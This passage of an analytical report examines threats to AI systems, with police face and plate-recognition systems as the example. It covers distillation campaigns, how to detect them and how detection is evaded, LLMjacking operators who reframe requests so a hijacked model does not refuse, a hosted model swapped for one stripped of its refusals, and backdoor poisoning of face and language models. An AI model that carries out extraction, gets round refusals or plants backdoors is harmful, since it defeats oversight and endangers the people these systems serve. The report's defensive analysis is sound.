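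On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

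According to the agencies, the companies sent requests directly, through cloud providers, and through resellers whose systems hide who is asking. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money. If an owner blocked one route, software automatically moved the requests to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers, in case the owner was deliberately making them worse.

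Some details in the agencies' account do not fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them to train later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for others to build on.

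The agencies also call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total it counted. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other models or without Anthropic noticing, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish how much of any company's progress came from distillation. The agencies' claim that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out whatever it spent on collecting data this way is better supported.

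### Whether distillation is theft

The Chinese government replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "technological self-reliance" and told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-owned Global Times, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson said the accusations had no legal basis and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them.

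American politicians call this kind of copying "theft". In April a House of Representatives committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. But the weights never left the owners' servers, and the companies accused of copying paid for at least some of the subscriptions. The American developers are themselves being sued by artists, authors and media organisations for training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's complaint in a long-running debate over when normal industry practice becomes fraud.

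The complaint about accounts opened under false pretences is stronger than the complaint about learning from answers. A company that opens thousands of accounts this way has deceived the seller, even if it would have been free to learn from answers it obtained honestly.

All those accused of extraction are companies. Zhao and colleagues do connect extraction with crime, citing WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots marketed to criminals, and a $35 million fraud in which someone imitated a voice. These connections look weak. WormGPT's makers reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model, so they didn't need to extract anything. A fraudster who wants to imitate a voice needs recordings of the person, but can get the software without copying anyone's model.

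A gang has little reason to run its own distillation campaign. It would need computers, engineers and thousands of accounts to produce something probably worse than a model it could download for free. It might still benefit from other people's campaigns. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and several of the accused companies publish their weights. Since people can also train the safeguards out of other open-weight models, distillation may affect crime mainly by making the free models more capable.

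### Defences and their cost to honest users

The simplest defence is to give less precise answers. If the service in the example with three unknown numbers rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, it would return 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, and the attacker would calculate weights of 1.69 and 0.44 and a bias of −0.85. These are noticeably wrong, but the line that separates yes from no would cross the axes at 0.50 and 1.92, close to the correct 0.5 and 2, so he would still get nearly every decision right. More than a dozen of the studies that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed built surrogates from labels alone, without probabilities.

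Withholding similarity scores may hurt honest users more than the attacker. An examiner checking a list of possible matches can use the scores to tell strong candidates from weak ones, and without them has to treat all the candidates alike.

Rate limits cap the number of queries per account. At 100 queries a day, one account would need about 356 years to send the 13 million queries that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. Under the same limit, a proxy service with 20,000 accounts could send them in a week. A limit low enough to stop the proxy service would also stop a customer with a large job. The three agencies suggest watching for accounts that use their full allowance from the first day, or far more than a single subscriber plausibly could. This spares most light users, but will sometimes flag a legitimate new customer who uses the service heavily.

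Rate limits work better if the owner knows who holds each account. Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often exploited the programmes for these groups. Genuine applicants have to hand over more documents and wait longer, and some will give up. Resellers weaken the checks, since the owner sees only the reseller's account. A House committee report, as described by ASIS International, found that Chinese users kept their access through resellers and other intermediaries even after American developers tightened controls. Attackers can also avoid identity checks by using stolen accounts.

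#### Looking for patterns in the traffic

A single extraction query usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

The detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 looks for this kind of pattern. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a batch of 1,500 new queries with batches of ordinary past traffic:

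D = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the ordinary batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

D is close to zero when both batches contain the same kind of query. The researchers compared ordinary batches with each other and set the alarm threshold above 95% of the resulting D values, so the owner doesn't need any examples of attacks.

The researchers tested the detector and six older methods on 14 combinations of extraction and ordinary queries. The older methods included PRADA, designed for image models, and Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a data point is.

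| Extraction queries in the batch | New detector | Mahalanobis | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% caught | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |

The new detector's main advantage is its low rate of false alarms. But a service that received 150 million queries a day would fill 100,000 batches and get about 300 false alarms daily. Each alarm covers a whole batch, so staff would have to read honest people's queries to find out which customers, if any, were responsible.

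The 5% row matters most in practice because proxy services deliberately mix in other customers' requests. Detection is much worse with smaller batches. In a test on five of the combinations, the detector caught 74.4% of 1,500-query batches at the 5% level, but only 1.2% of 100-query batches.

Attackers can also choose queries that look more ordinary, but this makes the surrogate less accurate. In the film-review test, it lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70% and the surrogate's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more determined attacker might do better.

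A patient attacker could do more damage by getting his queries into the sample of "ordinary" traffic. In a test where extraction queries made up 5% of that sample, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest batches and caught only 0.3% of batches with 5% extraction queries. Updating the sample automatically is therefore risky, but never updating it will cause more false alarms as customers' habits change.

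#### Spoiled answers and watermarks

The three agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Anthropic is developing something similar and says it does not want to make the service worse for legitimate customers. But an honest customer who comes under suspicion could get bad answers without knowing it. This would be hard to defend in a police system, because a deliberately weakened face search could put an innocent person on the candidate list.

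A watermark in the answers serves a different purpose from the watermark in the weights that Brown and colleagues tested. A language model can use certain words more often than usual according to a secret rule. Readers don't notice, but the owner can detect the pattern by testing a large sample of text. A surrogate that learns from the marked text may pick up the same pattern, which would give the owner evidence of copying but would not prevent it.

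Wang and Luan describe how an attacker can weaken a watermark by swapping words, paraphrasing the text, or translating it into another language and back. The attacker has to process every answer again and may lose some quality. A faint watermark has little effect on the answers honest users get, but a stronger one restricts the choice of words more.

Watermarking is poorly suited to police models. A number-plate reader returns only a few letters and digits, which leaves no room to hide a pattern. The owner could make it give wrong answers to a few secret inputs and check a suspected copy for the same errors, but a police force can hardly accept deliberate errors. Hiding a mark in the last digits of a similarity score would be safer, though an attacker could remove it by rounding the score.

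### A system that only officers can query

Most of these defences work better for a police system than for a public chatbot, because the police have far fewer users and know who they all are. The 100,000 queries in the attack on Gemini equal four months of face searches on the UK's Police National Database, and Moonshot's 3.4 million equal more than 11 years. Copying a narrower model might take fewer queries, especially if the attacker started from a face model that anyone can download. But even 10,000 queries would stand out if they came from a few officers.

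With a limit of 50 searches a day, one officer would need more than five years to send 100,000. The limit would rarely affect ordinary work, but in INTERPOL's five-day operation in June there were about 45 faces a day for each participant to search. A force would need a quick way to lift the limit during a major investigation, and someone to check afterwards that the reason was genuine.

Traffic detection could also help. At the UK database's rate of 25,000 searches a month, a batch of 1,500 takes about two days to fill. An attacker who kept to 5% of each batch could send 75 searches in that time and would need more than six years to reach 100,000. These figures are only a rough guide, since Liu and colleagues tested their detector on text, and a detector that works on one kind of data may not work on another. When they applied the original version of PRADA to text, it raised alarms on 51.6%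 of honest users. A riot or a terrorist attack would also suddenly change what officers search for.

A gang working with a dishonest police officer would probably not use his access to extract a copy of the face recognition model, because the copy would not include the police photographs that link faces to names.

### A supplier that sells the same model elsewhere

Allowing only police officers to use the model protects it much less if the supplier also sells it to private companies. A shop or an airport that installs the same face matcher on its own computers can run unlimited comparisons, none of which will appear in the police logs. A criminal could set up a company to buy the software, or bribe someone at a company that has it.

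He would then have a working face matcher, and would need to imitate it only if he wanted to resell it or keep using it after the licence ran out. He might also use the commercial version to study the police system's mistakes, but he would need to know that the two are the same. They may not be, because the UK database has run an older version than the one Cognitec was selling, and police choose their own match threshold.

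A force could pay the supplier to train a separate version for police use. An attacker could then learn less about it from the commercial product, but the police would pay more and might get improvements later than other customers. The force could also require the supplier to check its buyers and forbid extraction in its contracts. To enforce that ban, the supplier would need to see how customers use the software. It can do this when it hosts the model, but installed software would have to report its queries back to the supplier, which a police force would be unlikely to accept on its own servers.

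## Using a system through stolen or abused access

A gang that wants to know where a rival keeps his car would find a police officer's login far more useful than a copy of a number-plate reader. The copy could read plates, but the gang would still need cameras on the roads and a record of past sightings. The login gives access to the model, the reference database and the computers that run the search, and someone else pays for them.

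Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs a network of this kind across 49 American states. Its cameras record the plate, make, model and colour of every passing vehicle. Officers can search the records of thousands of jurisdictions at once, even by a description such as a bumper sticker, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*. Flock has more than 120,000 cameras, according to *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office.

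A criminal with a working login to Flock's camera network could find a witness the same way police found the gunman who killed two people at Brown University in December 2025. Police had little more than a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Flock's records gave them the full plate and showed that the car had passed local cameras 14 times since 1 December. They traced the man in less than a week.

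Stealing the equipment gives a thief much less. In September 2026 hackers tore down a Flock camera, copied nearly all the data inside and gave the files to journalists, according to *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026). *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also found the camera's encryption key. If the camera runs a recognition model, the copy presumably includes its weights, and this would be the closest known case to the theft of a police model. But in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*, Sinkewicz (2026) writes that a former Secret Service cybercrime expert thought the hackers had not compromised Flock's wider cloud network. They had one camera's software and no way to search what the other cameras had recorded.

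An outsider can use a stolen login to get into an AI system. An authorised user can misuse the access he already has by running searches for personal reasons. An attacker can also take over the server that runs a model. A control that stops one of these people may not stop the other two.

### Outsiders with stolen logins

Thieves often use malicious programs to copy passwords saved in victims' browsers, then sell them in bulk. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers call for FTC probe into Flock Safety* describes a November 2025 letter about stolen Flock passwords from two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Raja Krishnamoorthi, to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A database run by the security firm Hudson Rock listed stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts, and someone had reportedly offered Flock logins for sale on a Russian-language crime forum.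 Flock did not then require a second proof of identity, so a password alone could be enough to search billions of sightings.

This evidence shows that criminals had the means to get in, but it does not prove that any of them ran a search. Some of the passwords may no longer have worked. In the one case of a borrowed login that the article describes, federal agents on a Drug Enforcement Administration task force searched Flock with the login of a local detective in Illinois. The detective's department turned on the second proof of identity only after the case came to light.

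Programs have credentials too, usually a key that one program sends to another in place of a password. In November 2025 someone told Flock that it had left a key to its map service exposed. Flock fixed the problem in December and saw no sign that anyone had used the key to take data. In September 2026 a website published the names, types and locations of customers' devices. Flock accuses the person who reported the key of using it to download the data, and says that no plate images, video or criminal justice records were exposed.

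Van Pelt (2026), a critic of Flock, writes in *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* that the company either never checked whether anyone had used the leaked key or checked and missed it. Replacing a leaked key stops future use, but the owner also has to check old records to find out what has already been taken.

Early in 2026, Flock had a security firm, Bishop Fox, try to break into its products. The testers found two critical and seven high-severity flaws. Flock said in *Flock Security Testing 2026* (2026) that it had fixed these flaws and that the fixes had passed independent checks.

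### Officers who search for themselves

There is far more evidence of misuse by people with valid accounts. A Florida officer allegedly looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. A Kentucky officer is accused of using plate readers more than 2,000 times to track his ex-girlfriend, according to WTXL's *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026). A Texas officer faces 100 felony counts for allegedly running more than 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances.

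The Texas case comes from *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which lists 197 incidents involving automated licence plate readers (ALPRs). The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, compiles the list from news reports and public records. The list also includes wrongful stops and cameras from other makers, and many of the accusations remain unproven, so 197 is not a count of corrupt officers. The Washington Post found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras. The institute, which is suing two cities over plate readers, thinks its list is too short because officers seldom give specific reasons for their searches.

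Most of these officers were looking up partners, relatives or acquaintances, and few of the cases involved organised crime. Gangs may still be paying officers for searches that go undetected. An officer who looks up the same woman 700 times leaves a pattern that a colleague can spot, but one who sells an address to a gang needs only one search and can give a plausible reason for it.

Officers sometimes run searches for other people. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after making ten unauthorised searches for a co-worker who had no access to Flock. A deputy working for a gang could run searches for it in the same way.

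### Criminals who use other people's AI servers

Running a large language model costs money, and the company that hosts it may close the accounts of customers who use it for crime. Criminals can avoid both problems by using a model that its owner has left open to the internet, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking.

Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes a tool that automates attacks through hijacked AI models. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. The tool's operators took it for a real one and sent it their full instructions. They instructed the model to scan the internet for targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency for the attackers. The model was to continue for up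 to 100,000 steps without asking anyone. The operators also tried to keep it from refusing, for instance by describing the reading of secret configuration files as ordinary programming work.

The honeypot did not carry out any of this, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted but not how many real servers they had used. Other decoys suggest that attackers look for such servers constantly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment in which an internet scanning service found a fake AI server within three hours. The server received more than 113,000 requests over the next month, though only 23% were aimed specifically at AI. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, counted 35,000 attack sessions on their own decoy in 40 days and linked some of this activity to a marketplace where criminals sell access to hijacked AI systems. Companies ran the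 known distillation campaigns, but the buyers and sellers in this marketplace are criminals.

These scans would not find a face matcher inside a police network, but they might find a test copy that an engineer has put on a rented server. Symantec lists hastily set up test systems among the targets. If the test copy has access to the photographs, anyone who finds it can search for faces without a login.

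### The model that stopped refusing

An attacker who controls the server can also change what other users get from the model. Prime Intellect, an American company, hosts open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for customers who don't want to run them on their own computers. For 53 hours in November 2026, some customers who sent requests to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got answers from a different model.

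The company gives the details in *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026). An intruder replaced the model with a copy that someone had altered to remove its refusals. Anyone could download this altered version, so the intruder had no need to make it himself. Prime Intellect later compared the two versions on three sets of harmful requests:

| Test | Original refused | Replacement refused |
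|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The replacement did as well as the original on a science test and a test of using software tools, so a customer who checked only whether the model still performed well would not have noticed the swap. Sending it ten requests that the original nearly always refused would almost certainly have revealed the change.

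Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder had recorded customers' requests or reached its other models. It advised customers who relied on the refusals to review the answers they had received. It did not explain how the intruder got in or why. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hosted models, said the intruder had administrative access.

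The same kind of access to a police server would let a criminal tamper with a face matcher. He might alter it so that it never lists one man, and officers would trust the empty result. Test searches with known faces would show whether the system still worked in general, but they would miss this change unless the testers included the man's photograph. Comparing the hash of the running weights with that of the approved file would reveal the change. The comparison has to run somewhere the intruder does not control, or he can fake the result.

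### Which controls stop whom

| Control | Outsider with a stolen login | Dishonest user | Attacker on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Stops most | No effect | Protects administrators' logins |
| Least privilege | Limits what he can reach | Limits what he can reach | Limits how far he can spread |
| Recorded reason | Little effect | Deters some, leaves evidence | No effect |
| Audit of searches | May reveal him | Finds repeated misuse | Misses him if he bypasses the search page |
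| Second person's approval | Stops searches that need it | Works unless both collude | Can protect changes to the model |
| Removing old accounts | Makes some stolen logins useless | Stops former staff | Closes old administrator accounts |

None of these controls helps if an AI server accepts requests from anyone. Its owner first has to take it off the open internet or require a login.

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on the user's phone, so a thief who has bought a password can't log in with it alone. He may still trick the officer into typing both into a fake login page, then immediately use them on the real one. A hardware key prevents this because it works only with the genuine site. Wyden and Krishnamoorthi complained that Flock still accepted codes sent by text message and had no built-in support for methods that resist this trick. Officers have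 to carry the hardware keys, and departments need a procedure for lost ones. Even hardware keys don't stop an officer from logging in and letting a friend use the system.

#### Giving each account less to search

Least privilege means each account can reach only what its holder's job requires. Flock's camera network often gives accounts wider access than that. One officer ran a single search across 19,000 cameras in 1,558 cities, according to Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026). In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's public records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data, and the city shut its cameras down. A review in Henrico County, Virginia, found that fire marshals had access to Flock although state law forbids it.

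Storing data for less time also reduces what anyone with a login can see. In August 2026 Flock cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, with an exception for evidence in a particular case. Customers can still choose their own period. Flock says more than 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week, so most investigations would lose little. But in the Brown University case, a seven-day limit would have deleted the earliest sightings of the car before the shooting.

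#### Reasons that nobody reads

Police systems commonly prompt officers to enter a reason before a search. The Institute for Justice found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches in Norfolk, Virginia, over two years. One officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la" without anyone noticing. The officer who searched 19,000 cameras gave "LMAO" as his reason. In *The High Crime of “LMAO”*, Alajaji and Maass (2026) found similar jokes in search records from across the country and blamed weak rules and poor audits.

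Flock replaced the free text with a menu of approved reasons. Officers can no longer enter "LMAO", but the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, points out in *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* that they can pick a false reason from a menu just as easily. By January 2027 Flock will also require a case number, with an emergency override whose use is automatically reviewed. A supervisor can check a case number against the case file, which isn't possible with the word "investigation". A dishonest officer can still enter the number of a real but unrelated case, but this leaves a specific false statement that investigators can use against him.

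#### What audits have found

Atlanta's police department audited its officers' Flock searches for 2026 and flagged about 79 of 115,578 (0.07%) for further review, according to *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026). The city stressed that a flagged search is not proof of misconduct. The unflagged searches could also include misconduct, since a false but plausible reason looks the same as a true one. Spending one minute on each search would take one person nearly a year of full-time work, so departments need software to decide which searches people should examine.

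Flock sells its customers audit software. Croft (2026) reports in *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* that agencies in Georgia found more suspected misuse when they began to use it, and dismissed or arrested officers. In Savannah, it led to the dismissal of six employees. The rise in cases may partly reflect better detection, and it suggests that some officers had previously gone uncaught because nobody was checking.

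Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that Flock will make the tool compulsory by January. When it detects abnormal searches, it will lock the user out until the department has reviewed them. The Florida officer averaged more than 30 searches a month for the same car, so the tool would have locked him out long before he reached 700. It could also lock out a detective who is following a suspect's car every day, so departments need someone available to restore access quickly. The ACLU points out that nobody has independently evaluated the tool. It found some misuse in Savannah, but that doesn't show how much it misses.

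An audit also depends on who can see the records. When an officer searched another department's cameras, that department used to see his name and the license plate he searched for in a shared log. Flock removed both in December 2025 to protect officers and active investigations, according to a police reply quoted in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* by Have I Been Flocked, a site critical of the company. The concern is reasonable, since a leaked log could warn a suspect, but the other department can no longer spot an officer who keeps searching for the same car. It has to rely on the officer's own colleagues to do so.

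#### A second person and a closed account

Requiring a second officer to approve each search would stop someone acting alone, including an outsider with one stolen login. There is little evidence on how well this works for police searches, and it would be expensive. Atlanta's officers ran more than 400 searches a day, and a supervisor approving that many will soon stop reading them. A department could require approval only for nationwide searches and repeated searches for one plate, but this wouldn't catch a corrupt officer who needs a single local search. The Hall County case shows that colleagues sometimes help each other break the rules. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, wants a judge to approve searches instead, and dismisses Flock's changes as "window dressing". A judge would be more independent than a colleague, but also slower.

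Requiring a second person's approval is easier to justify for replacing a model on a server than for searching for a car, because administrators replace models far less often than officers search for cars. This requirement might have stopped the swap at Prime Intellect if the intruder had only one administrator's login, but not if he could switch it off.

Closing accounts promptly takes little effort. A retired officer's login works until someone disables it, and the officer is no longer there to notice strange activity. Departments can link the search system to the staff register so that an account closes on its owner's last day. They also need to keep a list of the keys that programs use, since these aren't tied to anyone's employment and may keep working for years after everyone has forgotten them.

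Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, defends the network by citing the missing children it has helped find and the murders it has helped solve. He says local communities, not Flock, decide how they share data, while the company gives them tools to hold individuals accountable. This argument is fair for dishonest officers, since only their own departments can discipline them, but less convincing for stolen passwords, because Flock could have required multi-factor login for everyone.

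### Keeping a powerful model from the public

A developer can also choose who gets access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software.

The argument for restricting access is that the same skill serves attackers and defenders, and whoever gets it first has an advantage. Mozilla ran Mythos on its Firefox web browser and found 271 bugs, according to the newsletter AI Engineering Signal (2026). Once Mozilla has fixed a bug, a criminal who later gets an equally good model can't use that bug against people who have installed the update. Restriction also keeps the number of users small enough for the developer to know who they are and cut off anyone who misuses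 the model.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. That supports Anthropic's caution, because the ability to exploit flaws helps criminals most.

Critics object that restriction only delays misuse. The newsletter, citing TechCrunch, reports that unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos in April. Other developers also catch up. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, restricting a model gives defenders about half a year before anyone can download a comparable one, and a developer can't stop someone from misusing a downloaded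 model by closing their account.

Half a year helps an organisation that installs updates promptly, but it does little for one like the victims of SamSam, whose attackers got in through flaws that were several years old. Organisations outside the programme have to wait for others to find the flaws in the software they use.

The restriction on this class of model did not last long. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Safeguards let far more people use a model, but they can also hinder defenders. When intruders using AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, Hugging Face reports in *Security incident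 disclosure* (2026). The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers.

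## Protecting training data from theft and tampering

Criminals who break into a police force's data can harm the people it describes, for example by publishing a witness's address. They can also use the data to train their own model, or sell the data to a company that wants to train one. If they can also change the data, they can poison it so that a model later trained on it misbehaves.

A thief needs only one record to expose a witness, and nobody can undo the exposure once the witness's address is online. Building a rival model takes a large part of the collection, as well as computers and engineers. An attacker may need only a few hundred altered files to poison a model, but has to plant them before training starts. If the police force notices the changes in time, it can restore a clean copy of the data.

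### Why police data is sensitive and hard to replace

Police records describe victims, witnesses and people whom police suspected but never charged. Most of them had no choice about being included.

Child abuse images are the extreme case, because a program that detects them has to learn from examples, and possessing such images is a crime in most countries. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* reports that in 2023 Europol planned to train a detector mostly on material from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation to which internet companies report suspected abuse images. Europol's fundamental rights officer wanted the material to include a balance of ages, genders and races so that the detector would work for all children. Europol had put the plan aside by the end of that year.

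Unchecked reports are a poor substitute for a collection that investigators have labelled. Germany's federal police told the magazine that 48.3% of the 205,728 reports they received from NCMEC in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. Someone has to look at the pictures to find the relevant ones, and a thief who stole a labelled collection would get the results of that work. Every further copy also violates the children in the pictures again.

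Biometric records, such as faces and fingerprints, are sensitive because people can't replace them. Storing templates instead of photographs offers only limited protection. *LBFTI* (2026) describes an attacker who has a stolen template and access to the face matcher that made it. He runs his own pictures through the matcher and uses the resulting templates to train a second model to reconstruct faces. He then gives that model the stolen template, hoping for a picture that both the matcher and a human would recognize as the victim. Police can make this harder by showing users only candidate lists, but a commercial version of the same software may reveal the templates.

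Other police data can't be replaced because its source no longer exists. Europol kept copies of messages from EncroChat and two other encrypted networks that police had broken into or secretly run. In 2021 it began developing seven models to sort the EncroChat messages. Inspectors from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, found almost no records of how Europol had monitored the training. Europol stopped the work after the supervisor began a formal review, and never used the models in investigations.

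A breach of police records may also expose future training data, because records collected for one purpose can later be used to train a model. The EncroChat messages were evidence before anyone considered training a model on them, and a custody photograph in a reference database today can be in a training set next year.

A company that wants an ordinary face matcher has little reason to steal police photographs. Researchers already use WebFace4M, a collection of about four million pictures of 205,990 people. The company could also use computer-generated faces. *Have I Seen You?* (2026) cites research in which models trained on such faces did as well as models trained on real ones, and sometimes better. Stolen police data would help a rival most with abuse-image detection, because there is no lawful public collection of those images.

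### The record of breaches

*Hackers repeatedly breached suppliers holding UK police data, watchdog finds* (Martin, 2026) describes a report on cyberattacks published in October 2026 by the inspectorate that oversees policing in England and Wales. The Police Digital Service, which monitors threats to police networks, recorded 252 security incidents in the first three months of the year, or nearly three a day, and 796 near misses, which caused no harmful breach. The 252 incidents include malware, attempts at unauthorised access, and accidental disclosures by staff. The inspectorate did not say how many involved a loss of data.

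Since 2021, hackers have also repeatedly broken into suppliers that hold police data. The inspectorate did not disclose how many attacks there were, which suppliers they hit or whether the hackers took anything. It found that most supplier contracts included no continuing security checks. Some staff did not know whether their suppliers had to report an attack promptly, and several organisations could not routinely see suppliers' security logs.

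In July 2026 intruders stole contact details from the Police National Legal Database, a reference service that every force in England and Wales uses. *UK's Police National Legal Database Reveals Data Breach* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they published the names, employers and work email addresses of police and other criminal justice staff, along with some details of people who had sent in questions. An extortion group called ExfilSquad claimed responsibility and said it had 135,000 records. The service disclosed the breach on 3 August. It found no evidence that passwords had leaked, and said it held no confidential information about victims, witnesses or offenders. The stolen records were not AI training data, but a criminal could use them to send officers convincing emails that ask for their passwords.

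The apparent breach of the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) could be far more serious. Police across the United States use this database to look up fugitives, missing people, criminal histories and stolen property. An anonymous source confirmed that the FBI was investigating, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, dates the attack to 19 November. Sabin (2026) writes in *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* that it could affect anyone who has been arrested or reported missing. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, refused to give details, citing the ongoing investigation, according to Starks (2026) in *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*. Who did it and what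 they took are not publicly known. The reports describe police records and do not mention AI training data.

| Breach | Suspected attacker | Data at risk | AI training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital ID, a supplier of police ID cards, 2023 | Criminals | Names and photographs of thousands of Greater Manchester officers; details of London police staff | None reported |
| FBI network holding wiretap data, 2026 | The Chinese state, reportedly | Surveillance records | None reported |
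| Police National Legal Database, July 2026 | Criminals | Contact details | No |
| US firearms agency (ATF), August 2026 | Criminals | Information about targets of investigations | None reported |
| FBI jobs website, September 2026 | Criminals | Details of employees and applicants | None reported |
| NCIC, November 2026 | Unknown | Police records | None reported |

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a police training set, and Clearview's leaks in 2020 are not known to have exposed its face images. The officers' photographs from Digital ID came with names, so someone could in principle train a model on them, but a few thousand pictures add little to the millions available elsewhere. The officers were at greater risk from a gang simply looking through the pictures.

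### How an attacker poisons a model

An attacker can poison a face recognition model by adding training pictures that share a trigger, such as a particular hat, and labelling them all with the same person's name. The model learns to link the hat with that person, so anyone who later wears it may pass as them. The model still identifies people without the hat normally. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) warns that an insider could use one to make a system mistake him for somebody with special access.

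The altered pictures don't have to look suspicious. In an experiment described in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), researchers added 500 poisoned pictures to a training set covering 1,595 people. They blended the trigger into each picture at 20 to 40% strength, so that a person looking through the set might miss it.

Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem either. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) examines programs that check whether the face in front of a camera is live or a photograph. Poisoned versions accepted photographs that carried the trigger. Their overall accuracy hardly fell, so an administrator who checked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

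Training a model on more data does not necessarily make it harder to poison. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and one more useful to an attacker might take more documents.

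A gang that wanted to poison a police model would have to find out which data the supplier was going to use, get the access needed to change it, and then wait for the supplier to train the model and the police to install it. There is no publicly confirmed case of criminals doing this to a police system. Tampering with the reference database would be quicker because no model has to be trained. If a man gets his photograph deleted from the database, the next search won't find him, though another force or a backup may still hold a copy.

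Police and suppliers can record a hash of each approved training file and check the hashes again just before training. They can also require two people to approve changes, and keep a copy offline. These steps reveal later tampering, but not poison that was already in the files when someone approved them. Pictures from the internet are a particular risk because an attacker can post poisoned ones and wait for a developer to collect them. Checking where each picture came from reduces the risk, but it takes time and usually leaves the developer with fewer pictures.

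### What a model reveals about its training data

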